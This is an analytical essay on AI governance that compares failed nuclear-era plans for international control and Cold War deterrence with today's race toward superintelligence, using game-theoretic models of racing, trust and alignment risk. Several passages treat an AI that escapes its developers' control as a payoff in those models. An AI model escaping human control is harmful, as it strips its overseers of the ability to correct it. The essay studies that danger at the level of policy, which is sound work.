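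In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". The Japan Times (2016) summarises these as the end of human life, a return to barbarism, and the unification of the world under a single government. Russell meant a government with a monopoly on all the major weapons of war.

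Russell was also more willing than Einstein to use force. According to the editors of his papers at McMaster University, he argued for forcing world government on other countries in an article he wrote within days of Hiroshima. In the late 1940s he wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only the Americans had the bomb, and scholars still argue about how far he was ready to go. In 1947 he and Einstein disagreed about the roles of the superpowers and the immediate steps towards peace. The philosopher David Blitz has studied the notes Einstein made that year on one of Russell's articles. Einstein and Russell worked together again in 1955, on a manifesto against nuclear war.

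Einstein's and Russell's conclusion follows if armed sovereign states cannot avoid major wars for long and any major war will now be nuclear. The first premise was reasonable in 1945, after two world wars in 31 years. But it was also the argument's weak point, because it assumed that the bomb would not change how governments behaved.

Others doubted the remedy. In *The Atomic Issue*, the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) objected that nobody could lock the bomb's secret in a chest or give it to an international commission, because little about the bomb was secret. Physicists everywhere had known the underlying science for years. Niebuhr was right about this, and the most serious plan for international control relied on owning uranium rather than on keeping secrets.

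### Schell and Deudney

The argument returned in the 1980s, when the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war might cause human extinction, and that nobody had the right to take that risk, even if extinction was uncertain. Disarmament alone would not remove the danger, because people would still know how to build the weapons. Schell concluded that humanity had to reinvent politics so that states no longer settled their disputes by war, but he left the design of the new system to others.

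Schell asked for much less in *The Abolition* (1984). States would agree to destroy their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks. A government that cheated would soon face rivals who had rearmed, so the knowledge of how to build the weapons, which made abolition seem impossible, would help to enforce it. States would remain sovereign and still deter one another, but without weapons ready to fire. The main difficulty is that a crisis could set off a race to rebuild, and the first state to finish would briefly have a monopoly.

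The political scientist Daniel Deudney generalized the 1945 argument in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people are secure only if some form of government covers the whole area over which they can easily destroy one another. Nuclear missiles extended that area to the whole planet, so a world of unrestrained states is no longer safe. But a world state that controlled every weapon could become a tyranny with no rival to check it. Deudney therefore wants states to bind one another through very deep arms control without creating a single ruler, somewhat as the American states did in their early union. His proposal is closer than Einstein's to what many people now want for AI, since a global AI authority could also concentrate power dangerously.

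### From Bohr's appeals to the Baruch Plan

The United States took some steps towards giving up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the attempt from 1944, before anyone had tested a weapon. In May that year the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill of a postwar arms race, and in August he warned President Roosevelt. Bohr wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating international control, but he did not explain how control would work. He thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he had mainly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk.

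In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, proposed that countries share basic science and then gradually admit inspectors. As the last step, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

The American government now needed a detailed plan. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, turned to consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

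The consultants started from the view that inspection alone would fail. If every country could mine uranium and run reactors as long as it made no bombs, inspectors would have to guess what a mine's owners intended, because a mine that supplies a power station looks the same as one that supplies a weapons plant. The inspectors would also know less than the engineers they were checking. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report, one worry was that inspectors would not know enough to recognise new threats. The consultants proposed making the dangerous activities themselves illegal for states. If only an international authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

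The new Atomic Development Authority would therefore own the world's uranium mines, refineries and fuel plants, as well as its own reactors and research centres. It would supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel, supposedly treated so that it could not be used in a bomb. The consultants were mistaken, as no such treatment exists. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have them all. Its scientists would also do weapons research, to keep up with anyone who might cheat.

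President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal and made several changes to the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a very different plan.

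| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | International authority | Private industry, under licence and inspection | Left to each country |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages | Given up at the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| Enforcement | Early warning and a balance of plants between countries | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Each country's own courts |
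| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which probably mattered least. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. By the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

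### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe say the failure had more than enough causes. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, since the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. Any schedule would have favoured one side at some stage, because only the United States had the bomb.

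Inspection was another obstacle. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned where to aim an American attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials thought they had plenty of time before the Soviet Union could build one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually predicted that it would take 20 years. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, so most people who heard the forecast could not check his reasoning. But in 1944 Bush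 and his colleague James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue in a 2025 report summarised by Hatz that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw it as a bid to preserve American dominance. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If unfairness was decisive, a more equal plan might have worked in 1946, but on Zaidi and Dafoe's account it would probably have failed too. What historians know of Stalin's intentions favours Zaidi and Dafoe's account, though the two acknowledge that there is much less historical work on the Soviet side.

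Some historians think Baruch was only weakly committed to international control, and one reads his plan as a deliberate propaganda ploy. Historians also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spies hardened American policy. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of the Cold War, has speculated that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

Given so many obstacles, the idea got surprisingly far. Zaidi and Dafoe think that radical proposals become possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has broken down. Both were true in 1945, when the great powers were already founding new institutions such as the United Nations. The same conditions also helped much more violent ideas gain a hearing. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst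 George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The opportunity had passed by the early 1950s. The UN commission was gone by 1952, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), and the far weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

### Was deterrence enough?

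The century ended without extinction, collapse or a world government. In a post quoted by UnHerd (2021), the researcher Stefan Schubert called Russell's prediction "quite wrong", and taken literally it was. One explanation is that the forecasters underestimated deterrence. The American strategist Bernard Brodie saw its importance as early as 1946, when he wrote that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them (quoted in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*). On this view, the bomb did change how governments behaved, and Einstein's premise about sovereign states stopped being true of the great powers.

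Forecasts about the spread of the bomb were too gloomy as well. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, with many more to follow. Only four of the eight built them (China, India, Israel and South Africa), and South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

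If deterrence and modest treaties were enough to contain the nuclear danger, we should be wary of claims that AI requires a global authority. Einstein and Russell understood the danger well but got the remedy wrong, because they did not see that something much less ambitious might work. Anyone who makes a similar claim about AI should have to show why less ambitious arrangements would fail.

Less demanding arrangements might fail for AI. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable because extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop giving its owner an advantage. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn likewise argue, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises continuously.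 They use this to argue against copying nuclear institutions, but it is just as much a reason to doubt that AI rivals will settle into a nuclear-style stalemate on their own.

The other reason is that Einstein wanted a new world order only as a means of preventing war. If deterrence could prevent war more easily, people could do without the new order. With AI, even if there were an easy way to prevent a catastrophe, people would still have to decide how to live with everything else the technology changed. So the failure of the 1945 forecasts is decent evidence that safety from AI doesn't require a world government, but weak evidence about whether a good future with AI requires broad agreement.

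### Or has the world been lucky?

In 1967, despite the years without a nuclear war, Russell still believed it practically certain that the next serious war would exterminate humanity, according to McMaster University's text of *The Last Essay*. He may have been right about the danger but too confident about when it would come.

The world went from 1950 to 2026 with neither a world government nor a nuclear catastrophe, which is strong evidence against Russell's confidence but weak evidence against a more moderate version of his view. Suppose his forecast meant a 90 per cent chance of nuclear catastrophe within 50 years, spread evenly over time, unless a world government came first. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for those 76 years without a world government would then have been 0.1^(76/50), or about 3 per cent. If he had said 50 per cent, which would still have been an excellent reason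 to try to change the world, the chance would have been 0.5^(76/50), or about 35 per cent.

The near misses don't show whether luck or deterrence prevented nuclear war. People who credit luck emphasise the mistake behind the 1979 false alarm, while people who credit deterrence emphasise how quickly other sensors exposed it. Both probably contributed, in proportions nobody can measure.

If the world has avoided nuclear war for 81 years in large part through luck, that record is no reason to postpone new institutions for AI. But the history also suggests that such institutions will be very hard to establish. On this view, the advocates of international control were right, and they had the world's most famous scientist, a sympathetic American government and the evidence of two destroyed cities on their side, yet they failed. People who propose similar institutions for AI need some reason to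 expect a better result.

The United States already had the bomb in 1946, but no country yet has a superintelligence, so a ban would not require anyone to disarm first. The leading AI countries also seem to be only months apart, whereas Groves imagined a 20-year American lead, so today's leader has less reason to rely on a monopoly. On the other hand, states owned the early nuclear programmes, and atomic energy earned almost nothing in 1946, so the commercial pressure behind AI had no real counterpart then.

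### The changes that did happen

The choice between world government and ruin also left out many other possible outcomes. By the 1970s, inspectors from an international agency were checking civil nuclear plants, Washington and Moscow had a direct crisis line, and most countries had promised not to build the bomb. The superpowers had worked together to limit its spread while competing in almost everything else. None of this existed in 1945, and Einstein would probably have considered it progress, though nowhere near enough.

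Governments also stopped treating nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons. In the late 1940s the American army expected to use them to slow an advancing Soviet force. Later the United States lost a war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, without using them. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The danger of drawing in the other superpower and a lack of suitable targets must have played some part, but a norm against nuclear use, which no treaty created, is at least a plausible part of the explanation.

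The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in RWTH Aachen University's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, observes that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. Signore Galilei draws a similar lesson for superintelligence, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The campaign group ControlAI is more ambitious. Its *Cold War to Code War* blames Baruch's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but seeks to make that step politically easier rather than abandon it. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that the choice depends on the technology, and that a broad structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical equipment that others can monitor. Today's most advanced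 systems arguably fit that description, but would fit it less well if they became cheaper to build.

This seems to me the most plausible account of the nuclear record, because it explains why Russell's forecast failed without assuming the old order was safe.

It is also the most encouraging one for AI, since governments could start with limited measures and add to them. But the nuclear measures came slowly. The international inspectorate came 12 years after Hiroshima, the crisis line 18 years after, and the first limits on long-range missiles 27 years after. Meanwhile, the number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Governments are unlikely to have that long with AI, because it keeps improving. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026 noted that no international mechanisms for governing AI existed yet.

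## What it costs each side to hold back

A government gives up almost nothing by not starting a nuclear war, but an AI developer that stops has a lot to lose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI will probably pack a century of technological progress into a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. Governments and investors act on such figures, although nobody can check them yet.

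Some of these losses disappear if everyone stops together. Military advantage is relative, so two rivals that stop at the same time both keep their position, as do competing companies. But the losses in medicine and economic growth remain even if every country keeps its word. If an AI treaty delays a cure by ten years, patients go without it for those years. Nuclear arms control involves almost no losses of this kind, and countries that build fewer warheads save money.

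### Building the bomb and using it

It was much harder to refrain from building nuclear weapons than from using them. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives each decision its own simple payoffs. Suppose that building nuclear weapons costs 1, and that a country with the only arsenal can take 2 from its rival. A country that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Each country therefore does better by building, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither built. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

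In the post's version of nuclear use, each side gets 0 if both refrain and −4 if both strike. If only one strikes, it suffers retaliation and gets −2, while the other gets −5 because the attack destroys some of the weapons it would have retaliated with. Each side therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for rabbits if they don't trust one another. With these payoffs, a government should refrain if it thinks its rival has at least a one in three chance of refraining too. The more secure both sides' retaliatory forces are, the less trust each side needs.

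The competition to build nuclear weapons largely followed the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma, and fear drove it at least as much as ambition. The United States built the first bomb partly because it thought Germany might, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the project if he had known the Germans would fail. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a similar mistake over missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. When the Americans discovered in 1961 that the true number was four, they had 40 of their own, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000.

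The 81 years without nuclear war therefore reflect restraint in using weapons, which is easier than restraint in building them. AI developers are deciding whether to build, and the nuclear superpowers did badly at that kind of restraint for decades. It worked better among countries that were far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give Argentina and Brazil as examples of states that had the technical ability to make a bomb but did not think a race worth the risk. By staying out, they could also get help with civil nuclear power.

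### A game for two AI powers

Suppose two countries each choose between racing towards superintelligence and holding back. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | r | 1 |

The outcome depends on r, the value of racing while the other country holds back. If r is 4, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

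Suppose that r is only 2, because the winner may lose control of what it has built. If a rival holds back, racing is then worse than holding back too. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is at least as good as racing if 3q is at least 1 + q, so q must be at least 1/2. This game is a stag hunt, in which a country that is fairly sure its rival will hold back has no reason to race.

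Restraint may also bring losses of its own, such as delayed medicines. If a country that holds back loses c whatever its rival does, the required probability of the rival's cooperation rises to (1 + c)/2. Each side then has to be 75 per cent sure of the other if c is 0.5, and certain if c is 1. If c is between 1 and 2, the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race but neither would hold back even if it trusted the other completely. In nuclear arms control c can be negative because restraint saves money, and at −0.5 a one in four chance of the rival's cooperation is enough.

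Reducing what each side loses by holding back can therefore help as much as making restraint easier to trust. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave today's AI applications in use, which should keep c well below what it would be if each side gave up AI altogether. How far below depends on how much of AI's benefit comes from systems that don't exist yet.

Abraham and colleagues derive the same two games from a model in which each country develops AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both face the same expected harm from a possible catastrophe. A country that accelerates alone might raise its chance of arriving first from 50 to 80 per cent. If that gain of 30 percentage points, multiplied by the advantage of coming first, exceeds the expected harm, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium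 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly concludes that adding cumulative risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

In a longer version of their model, Abraham and colleagues include the money that countries earn before advanced AI arrives. If it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns first. If a slower developer earns 1 less per round, the loss both sides would share in a catastrophe has to be 9 higher to keep them from accelerating. So even a country that cares little about winning the race may refuse to slow down, because it would lose income every round until the race ended.

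### How beliefs about alignment decide the game

The value of racing while the other side holds back depends on how likely the winner is to lose control. In the forum post's model of the AI race, the winner gains W if its superintelligence is aligned, and the loser loses the same amount. With probability p, the winner loses control instead, and both sides lose D. If neither side builds superintelligence, neither gains or loses anything.

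A country that races alone can expect a payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the chance of losing control, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. If p exceeds W/(W + D), this payoff is negative and the game becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 per cent if losing control is as bad as winning is good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that losing control is at least nine times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 10 per cent or less, and perhaps 99 times as bad, which lowers it to 1 per cent. It notes that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own figures an agreement with China should be possible.

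This is right, but crossing the threshold doesn't make an agreement likely. By the same comparison of payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is at least (1 − p)W/(pD). At the threshold, that minimum is 100 per cent.

The model also leaves out every benefit of AI except winning. The last column of the table adds a benefit, equal in size to W, that both countries receive if anyone builds an aligned superintelligence. Throughout the table, the harm from losing control is nine times as large as the benefit of winning.

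| Chance that the winner loses control | Trust needed, no shared benefit | Trust needed, with shared benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Racing always pays | Racing always pays |
| 10% | 100% | Racing always pays |
| 15% | 63% | Racing always pays |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 35% |
| 50% | 11% | 13% |

People who disagree about whether to race are therefore often disagreeing about alignment. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 per cent and someone who thinks it is 30 per cent can accept the same model, be equally patriotic and still reach opposite conclusions. The shared benefit matters most in the middle of the table, where many published guesses lie, and hardly matters once the risk is very high.

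The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and a race can start even if only one of them thinks the risk is low. A government that puts it at 5 per cent will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 30 per cent would much prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that the first government won't hold back, so it races too.

Progress on alignment can also make catastrophe more likely. Suppose both countries think racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and trust each other enough to hold back. If researchers then cut that risk to 8 per cent, racing becomes the better choice for both, and the world faces an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of none. The earlier finding that investment in safety can raise the overall risk comes from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). The paper also finds that beyond a certain point more safety does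 reduce the risk, because the rivals are already deploying the most powerful version they have. This isn't a reason to stop alignment research, since countries that don't trust each other will race anyway, and the research will make them safer.

### How much safety racers give up

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

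Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the safety levels at which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas for teams whose capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1. Only the pattern in the percentages matters, since nobody knows the real values.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
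|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, teams are most careful when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent at a lead of 0.2 and 20 per cent at a lead of 0.8.

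Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, so the highest score doesn't always win. They call a race more "decisive" the more reliably a small lead turns into victory. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a country can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety. When countries learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut corners if they are close. Sharing this information makes the race more dangerous overall only when the race is highly decisive, so Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information depends partly on leaving luck out of their model.

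Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the early nuclear programmes as evidence. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they had turned to secrecy and heavy spending. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in those years, and that alone would explain much of the change.

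These results give some support to people who want one country to have a long lead, since a leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing its place. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that the risk also depends on the country behind. That country tends to wait if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. If it is hostile and nearly as capable as the leader, it may gamble on an unsafe system to catch up, though the risk can fall once it has caught up. American and Chinese developers seem to be only months apart, so they are probably in this dangerous range.

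Their governments may also misjudge the gap. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. A boast like Khrushchev's could therefore work again, and could backfire in the same way.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence and argue that they are reasons not to race. One assumption is that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman draw three conclusions:

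1. Rivals would see a leading project as a threat to their existence. They might steal its results, which would erase the lead, or attack it, which could start a war between great powers.
2. A decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump also leaves developers the least time to work out how to control the system.
3. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies would also have overwhelming power at home. An American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

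They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to.

The argument works well against someone who expects a sudden breakthrough to let one country dominate the rest. It is weaker against a government that wants steady gains in income and military power, because Katzke and Futerman themselves say that gradual progress would probably not give anyone a decisive advantage. Such a government has less to fear from losing the race, but it also has less reason to think that winning would be fatal, and stopping would still deprive it of AI's ordinary benefits. Katzke and Futerman reply that a treaty could cover superintelligence alone, since a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. That seems less true now that the general-purpose systems sold by companies are also being used to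 help build their successors.

Katzke and Futerman also claim that countries could cooperate with far from perfect verification. Their illustrative payoffs, read as their text describes the game, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. With those numbers, an 11 per cent chance that the rival will cooperate is enough to justify restraint. But they give another example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, and that China is 20 per cent likely to build it if America does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build, because they would hold back only if they were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. Whether imperfect verification is enough therefore depends on how much leaders fear a rival's victory compared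 with human extinction.

### The case for leading

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the forum post, thinks an agreement would be unstable even if both sides understood the danger well, because either side could quickly break out of it and a few months' delay might leave the other permanently behind. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued similarly against a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, warning that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had just announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

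The commentator Hunter Ash, also quoted in the post, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether because a country can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused as a deterrent, while building a superintelligence and using it may be the same act. A country that kept its promise not to build one would then have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built an aligned system. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that commitments today depend largely on the parties having to deal with one another again. A rival that took effective control of the world would not have to worry about future dealings.

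Ash and Cotton-Barratt are right that the threat of retaliation, a large part of why nuclear states hold back, may be missing from the AI case. An agreement may still be possible, because in the stag hunt version of the AI race, a government that could cheat without facing retaliation would still choose not to, since its own system might escape its control. This restraint depends more on leaders' beliefs than nuclear restraint does. Every leader knows what a retaliatory strike would do, but a leader who is confident about alignment sees no danger in winning the race.

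It is also unclear how much a country would lose by coming second. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could get past the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, the country in second place would keep its deterrent, and both sides would have less reason to race. Sarah Kreps, however, argues in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) that faster development could itself improve stability between states.

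Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when leading stops being worth the danger. In their model, a country that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a country that pauses has none. The formulas imply that two equally capable countries that see no value in a rival's safe victory will both race if luck plays little role and a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does. If the outcome is twice as uncertain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one country is ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.

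These thresholds are probably too low for a real ban. In the model, when two countries pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, and does so more safely, so a country that pauses loses speed but none of AI's benefits. Under a long moratorium, it would lose the benefits as well.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging, citing the declarations, safety institutes and opinion polls of 2023 to 2025. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while the forum post notes that Xi Jinping mentioned loss-of-control risks in a recent speech. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Alibaba's plan gives some reason to doubt this, though a company's ambitions are not the same as a national programme. If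 Rendall and colleagues are right, an American sprint could create the competitor it was meant to beat, as American missile-building did after 1957.

### What the models leave out

Nearly all these models treat a country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, which may reward decisions that harm the country in the long run. The people who decide may also have private reasons to hurry. A commenter on the forum post observes that fast progress could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Company executives have shareholders to satisfy. None of the models treats the AI systems as parties with their own aims.

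Most of the models also end when one side wins, but the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence and risk losing control of it. Such a race would be more dangerous than the calculations suggest. Other omissions make the models too pessimistic. Abraham and colleagues note that hasty development could cause small accidents and a public backlash, so the country that rushed could end up slower. They also mention that a country might do better by coming second and copying the leader. Several models allow only racing or stopping, although a government could let development continue under much stricter safety rules, which would sacrifice less than a ban.

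An agreement can also change the payoffs. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A country that receives something for holding back loses less by doing so (a smaller c), so it needs less trust in its rival to keep the bargain.

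## What threats can and cannot secure

A threat can also make holding back more attractive by making the alternative worse. Nuclear rivals have relied on threats far more than on rewards or trust.

### How nuclear deterrence works without trust

Once both superpowers had a secure second-strike capability, neither had to believe the other's promises, as long as each side believed it could not escape retaliation if it attacked. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction (MAD).

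*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for deciding whether to strike first. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the fixed loss from attacking. Attacking is worthwhile only if the value of disarming the rival exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is 1, this threshold is about 12 when the strike is 90 per cent likely to succeed, 102 at 50 per cent, and 910 at 10 per cent.

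Governments therefore work hard to keep π small. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe how in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States divides its weapons among silos, bombers and submarines, and Russia and China also drive missiles around on trucks. Britain keeps its weapons only on submarines, but a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. British submarines also carry a "letter of last resort", which may instruct the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

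Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made MAD effective. Four of them matter most for a comparison with AI:

- Survivable forces. Enough weapons survive any attack to retaliate.
- A clear line. A rival may own missiles, but launching them is an unmistakable act.
- A known attacker. The victim can tell who launched them.
- A credible reply. The attacker believes that retaliation will come and will get through.

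### Deterrence and compellence

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, the use of a threat to make a rival do something or stop something it is already doing. Compellence is usually harder. A government that wants to deter can say what it will not accept and wait, but one that wants to compel has to set a deadline and often has to start hurting its rival. Compellence is also harder for the rival to give in to, because it has to retreat in public and worry that more demands will follow, whereas a deterred rival can say it never planned to attack.

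Compellence sometimes works. In 1962 Kennedy made the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba, but he also promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Compellence has worked less well on North Korea. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can do little to make it act against its will. Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear states depend less on power than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk, which is often the side defending what it already has.

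Threats are therefore better at protecting an existing state of affairs than at creating a new one. A government can deter its rival from launching missiles without the rival's help. It would find it much harder to threaten the rival into designing a fair way to share the gains from AI and running it in good faith for decades. Threats can still help indirectly. According to RAND, mutual vulnerability helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but diplomats had to find terms that both sides wanted.

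### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

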